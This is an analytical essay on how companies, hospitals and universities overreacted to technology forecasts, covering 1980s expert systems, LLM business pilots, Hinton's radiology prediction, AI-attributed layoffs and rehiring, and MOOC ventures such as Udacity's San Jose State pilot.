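According to Time, XCON was for several years the only expert system in commercial use by which other companies could judge the technology. It was an unusually favourable case. The consultancy Butler Cox (1987) titled the opening chapter of its report to senior managers "Expert systems: an opportunity for business now". Around the same time, IBM had 50 systems running and expected the number to double each year for the next few years. The chemical company Du Pont had 200 and expected 2,000 by 1990.

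DEC found the next stage harder to manage. Several groups started expert-system projects and competed for the few qualified specialists, so no group could hire enough. One group had to earn its budget from other departments, and Polit says this favoured quick projects over work that could have supported many applications. DEC eventually brought much of the work together in an AI Technology Center. It also began training its own maintainers, with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

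British firms had moved more slowly. In *Expert systems in UK business*, D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins updated a 1984 survey by approaching 15 organizations that seemed likely to have interesting experience, so the average company had probably done less than these. Most large organizations now had a project team, but the most advanced ran only 8 to 12 working systems, and some well-known firms had none in use yet. A typical project took between three person-months and two person-years before maintenance. Starting with a large project seemed to increase the risk of failure, mainly because of how people reacted to it rather than faults in the program.

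Specialist suppliers emerged to serve these buyers. Some made Lisp machines, workstations built to run Lisp, the programming language used in most AI research. Others sold "shells", expert systems without rules, to which customers added their own. INPUT's *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985) lists software packages at up to $80,000, plus $30,000 for a single-user workstation.

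General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun, which had far more customers, soon overtook the Lisp machines. The shells failed because customers wanted a system that already contained the knowledge; gathering it, as Senator explains, was the main cost of an expert system. Phillips (1999), who interviewed more than 20 people connected with the industry for *If It Works, It's Not AI*, blames inexperienced managers from academia, confusion over whether to sell products or consulting, and tools that did not work with customers' existing computers. The four best-known shell companies, Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group, have all since closed, sold their assets or passed to other owners.

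Market forecasts had encouraged both suppliers and customers. In 1986 the consultancy Arthur D. Little expected "thinking" computers to be a $126 billion business by 2005 (Associated Press, 1986). In *Early Expert-Systems*, the information-systems researcher Gill (1995) recalls a predicted $4 billion market for expert systems that turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller. The US Department of Commerce's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* gives a figure of that size for 1993, and *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), from a Cutter Information Corp. trade newsletter, gives a narrower one for 1989.

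| Source | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| INPUT, forecast made in 1985 | AI software and services, 1990 | $885 million |
| Cutter Information Corp., estimate | Income of US vendors of expert-system tools, including consulting, 1989 | $104.7 million |
| Department of Commerce, estimate | Expert systems in North America, including those that companies built for themselves, 1993 | $350 million |
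| Department of Commerce, estimate | All AI systems worldwide, 1993 | about $900 million |

The figures cover different things, so nobody can score INPUT's forecast exactly, but it was clearly much closer than the $4 billion forecast. A buyer in 1985 could have found INPUT's lower forecast just as easily.

People inside the market misjudged it too. The Cutter newsletter had predicted that vendors would sell 400 tools for mainframes (large central computers) in 1989, but they sold about 237. It still announced in early 1990 that "the AI winter is over" and that the mainframe approach had triumphed. The vendors that the Department of Commerce surveyed lost a combined $11 million or so from 1989 to 1992, largely because the mainframe business collapsed. Yet the technology remained in use after companies that sold it had disappeared, and the department estimated that 70–80% of Fortune 500 companies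 were using AI to some degree.

### What had become of the early systems by 1992

Gill used a telephone survey to trace an important subset of the commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue, and collected detailed information on each. Between 1987 and 1992, most of these systems fell into disuse or were abandoned by their owners, while about a third continued to thrive. This is equivalent to losing about a fifth of the remaining systems each year.

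The true rate of loss was probably higher, because a catalogue from 1987 would tend to miss systems that companies had already abandoned, and a telephone survey is most likely to miss those that nobody remembers. But companies may have had good reason to abandon some systems. A program that helps make a product has no use once the company withdraws the product, and Gill lists changes in a company's priorities among the main reasons for disuse.

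His other main reasons were that users did not accept the system, that the company could not keep its developers, and that it managed the move from development to maintenance badly. Most of the short-lived systems had not failed on technical performance or cost. This seems to contradict Senator, who blames the systems' brittleness, cost and inability to learn.

Both accounts can be right, because a failure can be both managerial and technical. Losing two developers is a managerial problem, but it ends a system only if the system needs constant attention from people with rare skills, which is a technical limitation. XCON would not have lasted long if DEC had lost its maintenance group. People who worked on a system may also prefer to blame their managers in an interview. Gill's evidence is still a serious objection to the idea that firms dropped these systems because the programs could not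 do the job, and it suggests that a short accuracy trial misses most of what later went wrong.

Rule processing outlasted many of the expert systems. Oracle and other database makers added it to their products, and companies used it inside the software that already handled their transactions. Senator thinks it naturally belonged there, because an airline reservation is handled by many people over several days, and the database, not the AI, connects the steps. Expert systems had also often covered too small a part of a job. Diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's day, so a program that only diagnosed saved little time.

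Expert systems still in use inside other software are easy to overlook. Some people in the industry told Phillips that once a program worked, they stopped calling it AI. Counting only the surviving programs still labeled "expert systems" would therefore make the technology look like a worse investment than it was.

Companies that waited could buy the same technology for far less. By 1990 most mid-sized expert-system tools cost between $5,000 and $8,000 and ran on ordinary computers. A firm with no urgent use for an expert system in 1985 lost little by waiting, though DEC would have lost years of savings.

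### Language-model pilots

The best-known figure about LLMs in business is that 95% of pilots fail. The figure, which Senator repeats, comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by researchers at NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. In the first half of 2025, they reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences.

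The 5% success rate is a share of all organizations, not of pilots. About 60% of organizations had evaluated AI tools for a particular task, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put such a tool into use with a marked effect on productivity or profit, so one in four organizations that ran a pilot succeeded. General chatbots were much more widely adopted, with about 80% of organizations investigating them and 40% putting them into use. The misreading comes partly from the report's own summary, which gives 5% as the share of pilots that produced large returns.

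Critics also object to the small sample and to the measurement of returns only six months after a pilot. The NANDA researchers judged success by what users or executives said about a tool, and they call their own figures only directionally accurate. They also had an interest in the conclusion, because they recommend AI agents that learn and remember, the kind of system their project works on. Counting official projects also misses unofficial use. Workers at more than 90% of the companies said they regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, although only 40% of the companies had bought a subscription.

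McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, uses a looser measure. In its survey, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that has stayed flat. This figure may overstate AI's benefits because it includes even tiny effects and relies on executives' estimates. It may also understate them, since faster or better work may not raise profit when competitors have made the same improvement and lowered their prices.

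Neither figure measures failure as Gill did, by following systems already in use to see whether they lasted. Hardly any LLM installation is old enough for that. Developers have since replaced the models that companies were piloting in early 2025 several times, so a disappointing trial from that period doesn't settle how well current products would work. The managerial problems Gill describes probably go out of date more slowly.

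Some of those problems should be milder this time. An audit firm that installs an LLM does not need to spend months extracting rules from its partners, which was the main expense in the 1980s. The hardware is also less likely to disappear from the market. The specialized machines for expert systems sold in small numbers, mainly to research laboratories, whereas the chips for LLMs come from Nvidia and other very rich corporations and work with a company's other computing equipment.

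Correcting mistakes may be harder, though. When XCON misplaced a part, an engineer could find the faulty rule and rewrite it. Nobody can do this with an LLM, because its knowledge is spread across an enormous number of numerical weights that people can barely interpret. The audit firm can change the model's instructions, supply better documents or add a human check, but it cannot be certain that the error won't return in another form.

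### Gains that arrive late

An installation that brings a poor return in its first years can still turn out to be worthwhile. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To benefit from a technology with many uses, firms have to redesign processes, train people and develop new products. This work takes labour and money immediately, but accountants do not record its results as output, so measured productivity falls. Later, when firms benefit from what they built, measured productivity rises faster than actual productivity.

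Suppose the audit firm earns $100 million a year with 500 staff, or $200,000 each. In the first year it moves 25 of them from client work to rewriting procedures, checking the system and training colleagues, and its income falls to $95 million. Income per head is now $190,000, so AI seems to have made the firm 5% less productive. By the third year the 25 are back with clients, the new procedures let everyone do 10% more work, and income per head reaches $220,000. If the firm had judged the system after one year, it would have cancelled it, and if it had cut staff to cover the shortfall, it might have lost the people who were rewriting the procedures.

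In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), Kristina McElheran and colleagues used US Census Bureau data on manufacturers and found that productivity tended to fall after a firm adopted AI, especially at older firms. Some early adopters later grew faster than their competitors. The data end in 2021, so they cover older kinds of AI, not LLMs.

The sponsor of any failing project can cite the J-curve and say that the gains will come later. The argument is credible only where the firm is actually reorganizing its work. If a company has bought a thousand chatbot subscriptions and changed nothing else, its only investment that could bring later gains is whatever its employees teach themselves.

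### Signs that an installation is failing

For the first year or two, a firm cannot tell a temporary dip from a failure by looking at its accounts, so it has to look at whether errors in the work are being fixed. XCON's measured results were disappointing in late 1980, but plant staff were reporting errors on a standard form, an engineer sorted the reports by cause, and each group went to someone who could fix it. If the audit firm's reviewers are finding the same mistakes in September that they found in March, and nobody knows whose job it is to correct them, the firm should not expect the third year to be better.

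Staff who have stopped trusting a system often stop reporting its errors and quietly redo the work by hand, so a fall in complaints is not necessarily good news. Licence counts and logins will not reveal this. The audit firm could pull 50 files each month and record how many the reviewers used unchanged, how many they corrected and how many they started again.

Another bad sign is when a system makes extra work for the most skilled people. In 1980 the oil-services company Schlumberger had a prototype program ready for testing that interpreted measurements from oil wells, but it was so slow that the company had to rebuild it, which took until 1983. Bobrow and colleagues concluded that a system that slows an expert down has only negative value. In an audit firm, the equivalent would be partners spending longer checking the AI's work than they used to spend checking a junior's.

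Gill's findings suggest that a system is likely to run into trouble if only one enthusiast understands it, if its money comes from a temporary innovation budget, or if no operating department has agreed to pay for its upkeep. The audit firm can easily test whether the system depends on one person by sending the project's leader on holiday for a month during a trial. It should also track how long each correction takes, because XCON became harder to change even while its performance stayed satisfactory.

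Some signs of overshooting appear before installation. Yoon, Guimaraes and O'Neal (1995), in *Exploring the factors associated with expert systems success*, advised companies to restrict purchases of expert-system shells, match the development method to the business problem and understand how a system would affect its users' jobs. A firm that buys the tool and then looks for a task has ignored at least the first two recommendations.

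Customers can also learn from how a supplier behaves. The Cutter newsletter's 1990 review came out late because vendors that had readily shared their sales figures in earlier years had become very reluctant to do so. A customer who noticed this would have had good reason to ask what would happen to the rules in its expert system if the vendor closed.

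## Cutting or freezing jobs before the technology is proven

An audit firm that believes the adviser's forecast has to make decisions about staff as well as software. It can dismiss junior accountants now, keep them but recruit fewer graduates, or go on recruiting and train everyone to work with the new systems. The firm can cancel the contract if it buys the wrong software, but staffing cuts are harder to reverse. Dismissed accountants will take other jobs, and a firm that hires fewer graduates now will have trained fewer experienced auditors by 2031.

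### The advice to stop training radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform these doctors, who interpret medical scans, within five years, or ten at most. According to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), American radiologists often train for five or six years, so hospitals could not wait to see whether he was right.

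Ten years on, AI can do a good deal of what Hinton predicted. By 2017 a model called CheXNet could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and American regulators have cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that most of these products look for one condition in one kind of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens to cover a modest part of a day's work. Their accuracy could also drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from hospitals that had not supplied the training data.

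The best evidence that AI helps in practice comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a randomized trial of 106,000 women, software marked suspicious areas and gave each image a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44% and that they found 29% more cancers, without more false alarms. Doctors later diagnosed 82 cancers between screening rounds in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier generation of mammography software had also done well in trials, but Mousa notes that when seven American clinics adopted it, their doctors carried out 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. The Swedish trial is much stronger evidence because it took place within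 ordinary screening, but at least one radiologist still read every image.

General-purpose AI models were far behind radiologists until recently. In September 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* tested five of them on 50 difficult cases. Qualified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and the best model 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, had reached 51%. The same laboratory's 2026 version has 200 cases, and the best model came close to the radiologists on raw accuracy. Its main score deducts points for confident mistakes and allows "I don't know" as an answer. By that measure, the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even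 when they're wrong*. Hinton's outer limit of ten years was therefore nearly right for diagnostic accuracy on hard images, but too early for judging when to leave the diagnosis to someone else.

Hospitals and training programmes ignored the advice. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the number of practising radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. At the Mayo Clinic, which uses AI heavily, the number of radiologists rose from about 260 to more than 400, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. Programmes offered 1,129 first- and second-year training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2022 and 1,239 in 2026, and filled 98% of the 2026 posts, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie (2026).

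If every American radiology programme had followed the advice and stopped admitting trainees in 2017, no new radiologists would have qualified between 2022 and 2026, because training takes five years. At roughly 1,100 places a year, the country would now be short of another 5,500 radiologists, after a period in which caseloads rose by 25%. Programmes that noticed the mistake in 2021 and reopened at once would not have produced new radiologists until 2026.

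Some students may have taken the advice even though institutions did not. In a São Paulo survey, *Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty*, 26 of 101 medical students had considered radiology, and 11 of those had dropped the idea because of AI. In France, according to *Interventional radiology and artificial intelligence in radiology*, radiology fell from the most attractive specialty in 2012 to seventh in 2017. Hinton spoke only near the end of that period, so he can't have caused most of the fall. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025) shows that American applicants fell from 2,014 in 2023 to 1,759 in 2025, and APDR, the association of radiology programme directors, has recorded a further decline since then. That drop began seven years after the advice and just after ChatGPT appeared, so general anxiety about AI is a likelier cause than Hinton. But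 students choose a specialty for several reasons, and nobody has isolated the effect of AI.

### Why a partly right forecast gave the wrong staffing advice

Hinton forecast what AI would be able to do, then gave staffing advice as if he had forecast its effect on jobs. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, found the argument compelling at the time. In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, Gans separates the prediction that AI would do the diagnostic task, which was within Hinton's expertise, from the advice to stop training radiologists, which depended on many things outside it. In 2025 Hinton conceded that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He maintained that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

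The staffing forecast needed at least two more numbers. One is the share of their time that radiologists spend reading images. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals that found it was 36%, with the rest spent supervising examinations, advising other doctors, teaching and doing similar work. If AI took over all the reading and nothing else changed, hospitals would still need 64% of their radiologists. Because the study covered only hospitals, it may underestimate the exposure of radiologists who read scans remotely all day.

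The other number is how much more imaging doctors order once it becomes quicker and cheaper. If AI did all the reading, the remaining work would have to grow by about 56% to keep every radiologist busy (1 ÷ 0.64 = 1.56). American imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, while hospitals were replacing film with digital systems, although scanners also improved in those years, so the switch from film was not the only cause. AI's savings so far have been smaller. If the Swedish saving of 44% applied to every kind of scan, it would free about 16% of a radiologist's time (0.44 × 36%), which is less than the recent growth in caseloads.

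Law and insurance also protected radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurers, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes alone, because one faulty program could harm many patients at once.

These protections make the survival of radiologists weaker evidence about other occupations. Gans finds it reassuring for everyone else because radiology was an obviously exposed job, but most occupations have no legal requirement that a human sign the result. Mousa mentions content moderation, where machines make 94% of the decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. Auditing probably falls between radiology and content moderation, because a qualified person has to sign the accounts but no rule sets how many juniors must prepare them.

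### What employers did when told that AI could do more

German tax firms provide better evidence of how employers respond to such information, because researchers randomly assigned who received it. For *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) emailed the country's whole official register of tax advisers and analysed 1,736 responses to a survey that ran from November 2024 to April 2025. Each respondent estimated what share of the core tasks in four tax occupations software could already do. A control group then saw only their own answers, while the others saw theirs next to estimates from the research institute of the federal employment agency. The institute's estimates were 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. Almost all respondents had given lower estimates, with 99.3% below the institute's figure for clerks.

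Respondents who saw all four figures raised their own estimates by 9 to 13 percentage points. Brüll and colleagues then measured how these revised estimates affected their plans.

| Outcome | Control group or baseline | Effect of the higher estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Planned hiring over three years, as a share of staff | 13.6% | No detectable change |
| Planned dismissals over three years, as a share of staff | 23.1% | No detectable change |
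| Posted a vacancy, April to August 2025 | 1.3% | No detectable change |
| Plan further training for staff | 76% | +5 points |
| Plan to adopt AI | 71% | +9.4 points |
| Expected profit growth | 10.4% | +2.6 points |
| Expected wage growth | 6.3% | +0.3 points |

The vacancy figures matter most because they come from job advertisements, not respondents' stated plans, but they are too imprecise to settle the question. Plausible effects range from a fall of 0.19 percentage points to a rise of 0.50, and the lower end would be a drop of about a seventh from the base of 1.3%. Four months is also a short time for a firm with nine employees, the median in this sample, to change its recruitment.

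Tax firms had unusually good reasons to keep their staff. There were more than three vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk, so a firm that dismissed one might not find a replacement. A government schedule fixes many fees, so a firm whose clerks work faster has little need to cut prices and earns more by taking on clients. Some respondents said that clients want to talk to a person, and that some clients still bring in a year's receipts in a shoebox. The respondents represent only about 2% of the addresses on the register. They also learned what software could already do, which is less alarming than a forecast that whole jobs will vanish.

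The firms that already used AI regularly responded a little differently to the estimates. They planned fewer hires and fewer dismissals, so their staff would turn over more slowly. This is a small result within one subgroup, but it resembles what larger companies have done since.

### Dismissals and reversals

Stories about companies that cut jobs for AI and then changed their minds usually group very different events together. Quartz, for example, lists Ford, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and IBM as firms that reversed such cuts, but only the bank clearly did.

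Commonwealth Bank cut more than 40 customer service jobs in 2025 and installed an AI voice bot to take the calls. The number of calls rose instead of falling. The bank reversed the cuts within the year and admitted that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". This was a small overshoot and very probably a response error too, since the bank could have run the bot alongside its staff for a few months and counted the calls.

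Over three years, Ford hired 350 veteran engineers to deal with faults that its automated systems had missed. An executive said the company had wrongly assumed that AI would turn design requirements into a good product without experienced people overseeing it. Some of the engineers were returning to Ford, but Quartz describes no AI layoffs that the hiring reversed. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, credits the effort with reducing warranty and recall costs by hundreds of millions of dollars.

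IBM's case is better described as two separate decisions than as a reversal. Its AI system resolves about 94% of staff requests to the human resources department, and people still handle the other 6%, which include questions of ethical judgment. IBM later announced that it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, across all its businesses. Nickle LaMoreaux, its head of human resources, said that without junior recruits the company would have nobody to promote in three to five years. Nothing in this suggests that IBM gave the automated work back to people, so the automation appears from the outside to have lasted.

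Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the most disputed example. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. The following year its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that focusing on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. The company rejects the word "reversal" because the assistant still handles most enquiries. Its objection has some merit, since Klarna also kept most of its staff reduction. It had largely stopped recruiting in 2023 and let its workforce shrink as people left, and by late 2025 it was still far smaller than in 2022.

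Job cuts that are never reversed attract little attention, so a list of famous reversals can't show how common reversals are. Rehiring is also a poor measure of what a cut costs. In *We laid him off. Then we hired him back* (Colacurcio, 2026), Maria Colacurcio, chief executive of the software company Syndio, describes eliminating several posts in May 2026 and giving some of the remaining staff bigger jobs with a quota. Within a few months, several people had resigned whom she had expected to keep. In August she rehired a labour economist she had let go. A count of rehired staff would include the economist but miss the resignations, which were probably more expensive.

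### What the surveys of regret measure

In a survey by Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, 39% of business leaders had eliminated jobs as part of introducing AI, and 55% of those leaders later called the cuts a mistake. That is about 21% of everyone surveyed (0.39 × 0.55), although the result is widely repeated as 55% of companies regretting the jobs they cut for AI. Of the other 45% of leaders who had made cuts, some may have been right to make them, and others may not have wanted to admit an error.

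The staffing firm Robert Half, which earns fees when employers recruit, reported in April 2026 that nearly one in three American hiring managers had cut a position because of AI and then brought someone back for the same or a similar role. If 39% of these managers had made such cuts, as in Orgvue's sample, more than three-quarters of those who cut would have brought someone back. The two surveys must have reached different kinds of employer or asked different questions.

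Both figures also need a baseline, because companies rehire people after ordinary layoffs too. Visier, which analyses workforce data, puts the usual rate at about 5% of those laid off. That can't be compared directly with Robert Half's 30%, which is a share of managers, not of laid-off employees. If each dismissed employee has a 5% chance of returning, a manager who cuts seven posts has a 30% chance of rehiring at least one person (1 − 0.95⁷). Robert Half also counts hiring a new person into a similar role, which Visier's figure leaves out. A manager who cuts only one or two posts has at most a 10% chance of rehiring someone at the usual rate, so the survey may well show that AI layoffs are reversed more often than ordinary ones, but it can't show how much more often.

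Regret surveys are also subject to the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey demonstrated with medical cases. Managers may judge a job cut by whether the software later worked, rather than by whether the evidence justified the cut at the time.

### AI as the stated reason

Some cuts that companies attribute to AI have other causes, such as falling sales or earlier overhiring. Critics call this AI washing. In May 2026 American employers announced about 97,000 job cuts and gave AI as the reason for 38,579 of them, or 40%, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which records the reasons employers give. Chief executives would usually rather tell investors that the company is becoming more efficient than that it is losing customers, so the true share is probably lower.

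Citing Julie Averill, a former Lululemon executive, Colacurcio contrasts AI washing with "AI wishing", in which leaders believe they can solve a problem by waving AI at it. Of the two, only AI wishing is an adaptation to a forecast. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan argued in Harvard Business Review in January 2026 that it is common. From a survey of about a thousand executives, they concluded that companies were laying people off because of AI's potential, not its performance.

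Overshoots are hard to count when companies blame AI for cuts they made for other reasons. A retailer that does this after weak sales will look like a successful adopter if it stays small, and like a company that overshot if sales recover and it rehires, though AI had nothing to do with either outcome. An outsider can sometimes tell whether AI replaced the workers by asking which tasks they did, which system does those tasks now, and when it started. If no system has started doing the work, the company made the cuts because of a forecast or for some other reason.

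### Posts that nobody fills

A company can also reduce its staff without dismissing anyone, by replacing only some of the people who leave. Such reductions are hard to trace to AI. For instance, if hiring in an occupation fell within months of ChatGPT's release, something else would probably explain much of the fall, since few firms could have replaced much work with AI by then.

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reviews conflicting research on whether AI is shutting out young workers in particular. One American study found a substantial fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, with no similar gap for experienced workers. Another found that the link between AI and falling junior recruitment weakens after accounting for remote work, since the jobs most exposed to AI are often ones people can do from home. A third found no significant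 relative rise in unemployment among recent graduates, and in Germany the recession seems to explain more than AI does. In data from 110 economies, online job advertisements declined after ChatGPT's release in the occupations more exposed to AI, relative to other occupations, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones.

Rost and Stephany also surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026. On average, the managers expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, more for beginners than for experienced staff. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more experienced people to supervise AI, but the managers did not expect this. In an experiment within the survey, each manager imagined a lasting need for extra capacity, for work that was either standardized or required judgment and knowledge of the context. Managers given the second kind of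 work were less willing to use AI in place of an entry-level recruit, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale, and considered checking the output slightly more important.

The tax firms had not changed their hiring, but these managers expect to hire less. The later survey asked directly about the effect of AI, reached larger firms in other industries and took place more than a year later, so the difference may reflect a change in views, the sample or only the question. The managers' expectations are also the kind of forecast about AI's effects that can be self-fulfilling.

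Hiring too few people is a hard mistake to notice. If a bank dismisses 40 people and has to rehire them, the press reports it and a survey counts it, but an audit firm that recruits 30 too few graduates has nobody to rehire. The shortage of people ready to lead an audit appears four or five years later, when the firm may blame the labour market. LaMoreaux described the same danger at IBM: "There's no pipeline; the well simply dries up."

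### Cutting, slowing or retraining

For the audit firm, the three choices differ mostly in what happens if the adviser is wrong.

| Choice | If AI can do the work by 2031 | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss juniors now | Saves the most, provided the firm can cover their work until then | Pays severance and then recruitment, and may lose staff it meant to keep |
| Recruit fewer graduates | Reaches a smaller size gradually | Can recruit more the next year, but is left with thin year groups |
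| Keep and retrain everyone | Pays some salaries longer than necessary | Has spent money on training, some of which is still useful |

Ordinary departures make dismissals less necessary than they look. Suppose the firm has 500 staff and 15% leave each year. If it replaced nobody, it would have about 222 people after five years without dismissing anyone. Since the adviser's forecast gives it five years, the firm can keep pace with even a drastic version by adjusting recruitment each autumn. It could fill 45 of the 75 posts that fall vacant in the first year, then fill more or fewer the next year depending on how the system performs. However, it cannot choose who leaves, and it may lose the people it most needs to supervise the AI. A firm with very low turnover does not have this option, and one that is running out of cash may not have the time.

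Firms can overshoot on retraining too. After seeing the institute's estimates, the German tax advisers were 4.8 points more likely to expect that prompt engineering, or wording instructions for an AI model, would matter in their work. A long course in it may be worth little once models need less careful wording. Training in how to check an audit file is safer, because the firm needs that skill whether a person or an AI prepares the file.

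People also lose skills they stop using. In a 2025 Polish study that The Decoder describes, doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations without it, down from 28.4% before they started using AI. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. But if the audit firm keeps its accountants mainly to catch the system's errors, it should have them complete some audits by hand every year and count those hours as part of the system's cost.

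## Building new programmes: universities, online courses and AI

The university with the accounting degree can also respond to its adviser by setting up a separate online venture, signing a contract with a technology company, opening a new degree in AI and auditing, or changing its rules on how students use AI. Or it could wait and see how these work elsewhere. Universities have tried all five, most visibly after 2011, when they heard that free online courses were about to replace much of what they did.

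### The forecasts of 2012

Sebastian Thrun taught one of Stanford's open courses in 2011 and then founded the course provider Udacity. Wired, as quoted in Hack Education's *Minding the Future* (2013), reported his forecast that "in 10 years, job applicants will tout their Udacity degrees" and that in 50 years there would be "only 10 institutions in the world delivering higher education". In June 2012 Thrun told Forbes, in an interview excerpted by Continuing Ed Update (2012), "It's pretty obvious that degrees will go away", which is hard to reconcile with his forecast about Udacity degrees. He reasoned that people now change careers too often for a single period of study after school to be enough.

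Other advocates expected less. Stanford's president, John Hennessy, predicted "lots of free, or nearly free, offerings" but thought small classes with great teachers would remain the gold standard, according to *Annals of Higher Education*, a New Yorker article on MOOCs. Daphne Koller, who co-founded Coursera, expected to reach people who had no access to a university. Even the cautious forecasts attracted money, with Harvard, MIT, Caltech and the University of Texas together pledging tens of millions of dollars.

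Universities had heard similar forecasts a decade earlier. In 2000 the British government set up UK e-University to sell British degrees online around the world. It recruited 900 students against a target of 5,600 before the government's funding council wound it up in 2004. It had spent about £50 million, or more than £55,000 per student, much of it on its own technology. A House of Commons committee concluded in 2005 that the venture had built its product without finding out what students wanted. Columbia University's Fathom, a company that sold courses and scholarly material online, also began in 2000. Few visitors would pay, and Columbia closed it in 2003 after spending about $25 million. In both cases the technology delivered the courses well enough, but the adoption forecasts were wrong.

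### Virginia changes its president

On 8 June 2012, the two leaders of the University of Virginia's governing board asked Teresa Sullivan, who had been the university's president for nearly two years, to resign. Eight days earlier the board's chair, Helen Dragas, had sent her deputy a newspaper article about the "coming revolution" in higher education, according to emails described in The Nation's *Sullivan Resignation Spotlights Debate About Online Education*. Dragas later wrote that Stanford, Harvard and MIT had brought online learning into the mainstream "virtually overnight", and that Virginia had "no centralized approach" to it, as Virginia Magazine's *After the Storm* reports.

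*College and University Governance* (2013), an investigation by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), describes how the decision to remove Sullivan came about. Dragas spoke to the board members one at a time. Only one disagreed outright, none asked for a meeting, and none contacted Sullivan. The faculty senate then voted no confidence in the board, and on 26 June the board voted unanimously to keep her. The AAUP represents professors and was on Sullivan's side, but the dates and votes are not in dispute. The AAUP also found that the reasons for the removal had never been fully explained. Dragas had also cited money, and the state's share of the budget had fallen from 24% to under 6% in twenty years, so the forecast about online courses was only one cause.

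The board was also wrong about its own university. Sullivan had given it an academic strategy on 3 May, according to Virginia Magazine's *Timeline*. eCampus News' *U-Va. deans hatched online plan* (2012) reports that Virginia's deans were working on a deal with Coursera on the day Dragas asked her to go. The university soon signed up for four Coursera courses, a modest and reversible response to an uncertain forecast. The board could have learned of the plan by asking. Seeking Sullivan's resignation was a response error, regardless of how MOOCs turned out.

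### San Jose State and Udacity

San Jose State University made a far smaller commitment. Encouraged by California's governor, it agreed to build three mathematics courses with Udacity and offer them for credit in spring 2013. The courses were open to its own students and to outsiders, including pupils at a high school in a poor area. A Gates Foundation grant covered the fees at first, and the courses later cost $150 each. That April, Thrun described the pilot of 300 students as "all set up to scale", according to EdSurge's *Udacity's Sebastian Thrun On the Future of Education* (2013).

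In *SJSU+ Augmented Online Learning Environment Pilot Project* (2013), Firmin, Schiorring and colleagues analysed 213 of the spring students, of whom 71 (33.3%) passed with the required grade of C or better.

| Course | Classroom version at San Jose State | Online, spring: San Jose State students | Online, spring: everyone else | Online, summer: all students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remedial maths | 34–54% (students repeating it, 2004–2009) | 29.8% | 17.6% | 29.8% |
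| College algebra | 76% (spring 2013) | 50.0% | 11.9% | 72.6% |
| Elementary statistics | 75% (spring 2013) | 54.3% | 48.7% | 72.6% (doubtful) |

The figures in the summer column come from the blog The Cite. It lists the same rate for algebra and statistics, so the second figure is probably a copying error. But Campus Technology's *SJSU MOOC Study Reveals Achievement Gains but Low Retention Rates* (2013) confirms that two of the three courses did better than their classroom versions that summer.

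Published pass rates for the spring vary because people counted different students. The Los Angeles Times' *San Jose State will suspend online courses offered with Udacity* (2013) reported pass rates of 20–44%. Leaked slides discussed in Hill's *SJSU and Udacity* (2013) gave 29–51% for San Jose State's own students and 12–45% for the rest. Firmin and colleagues left out 36 students who withdrew or received an incomplete grade. Counting them as not passing lowers the overall rate from 33.3% to 28.5% (71 of 249 students).

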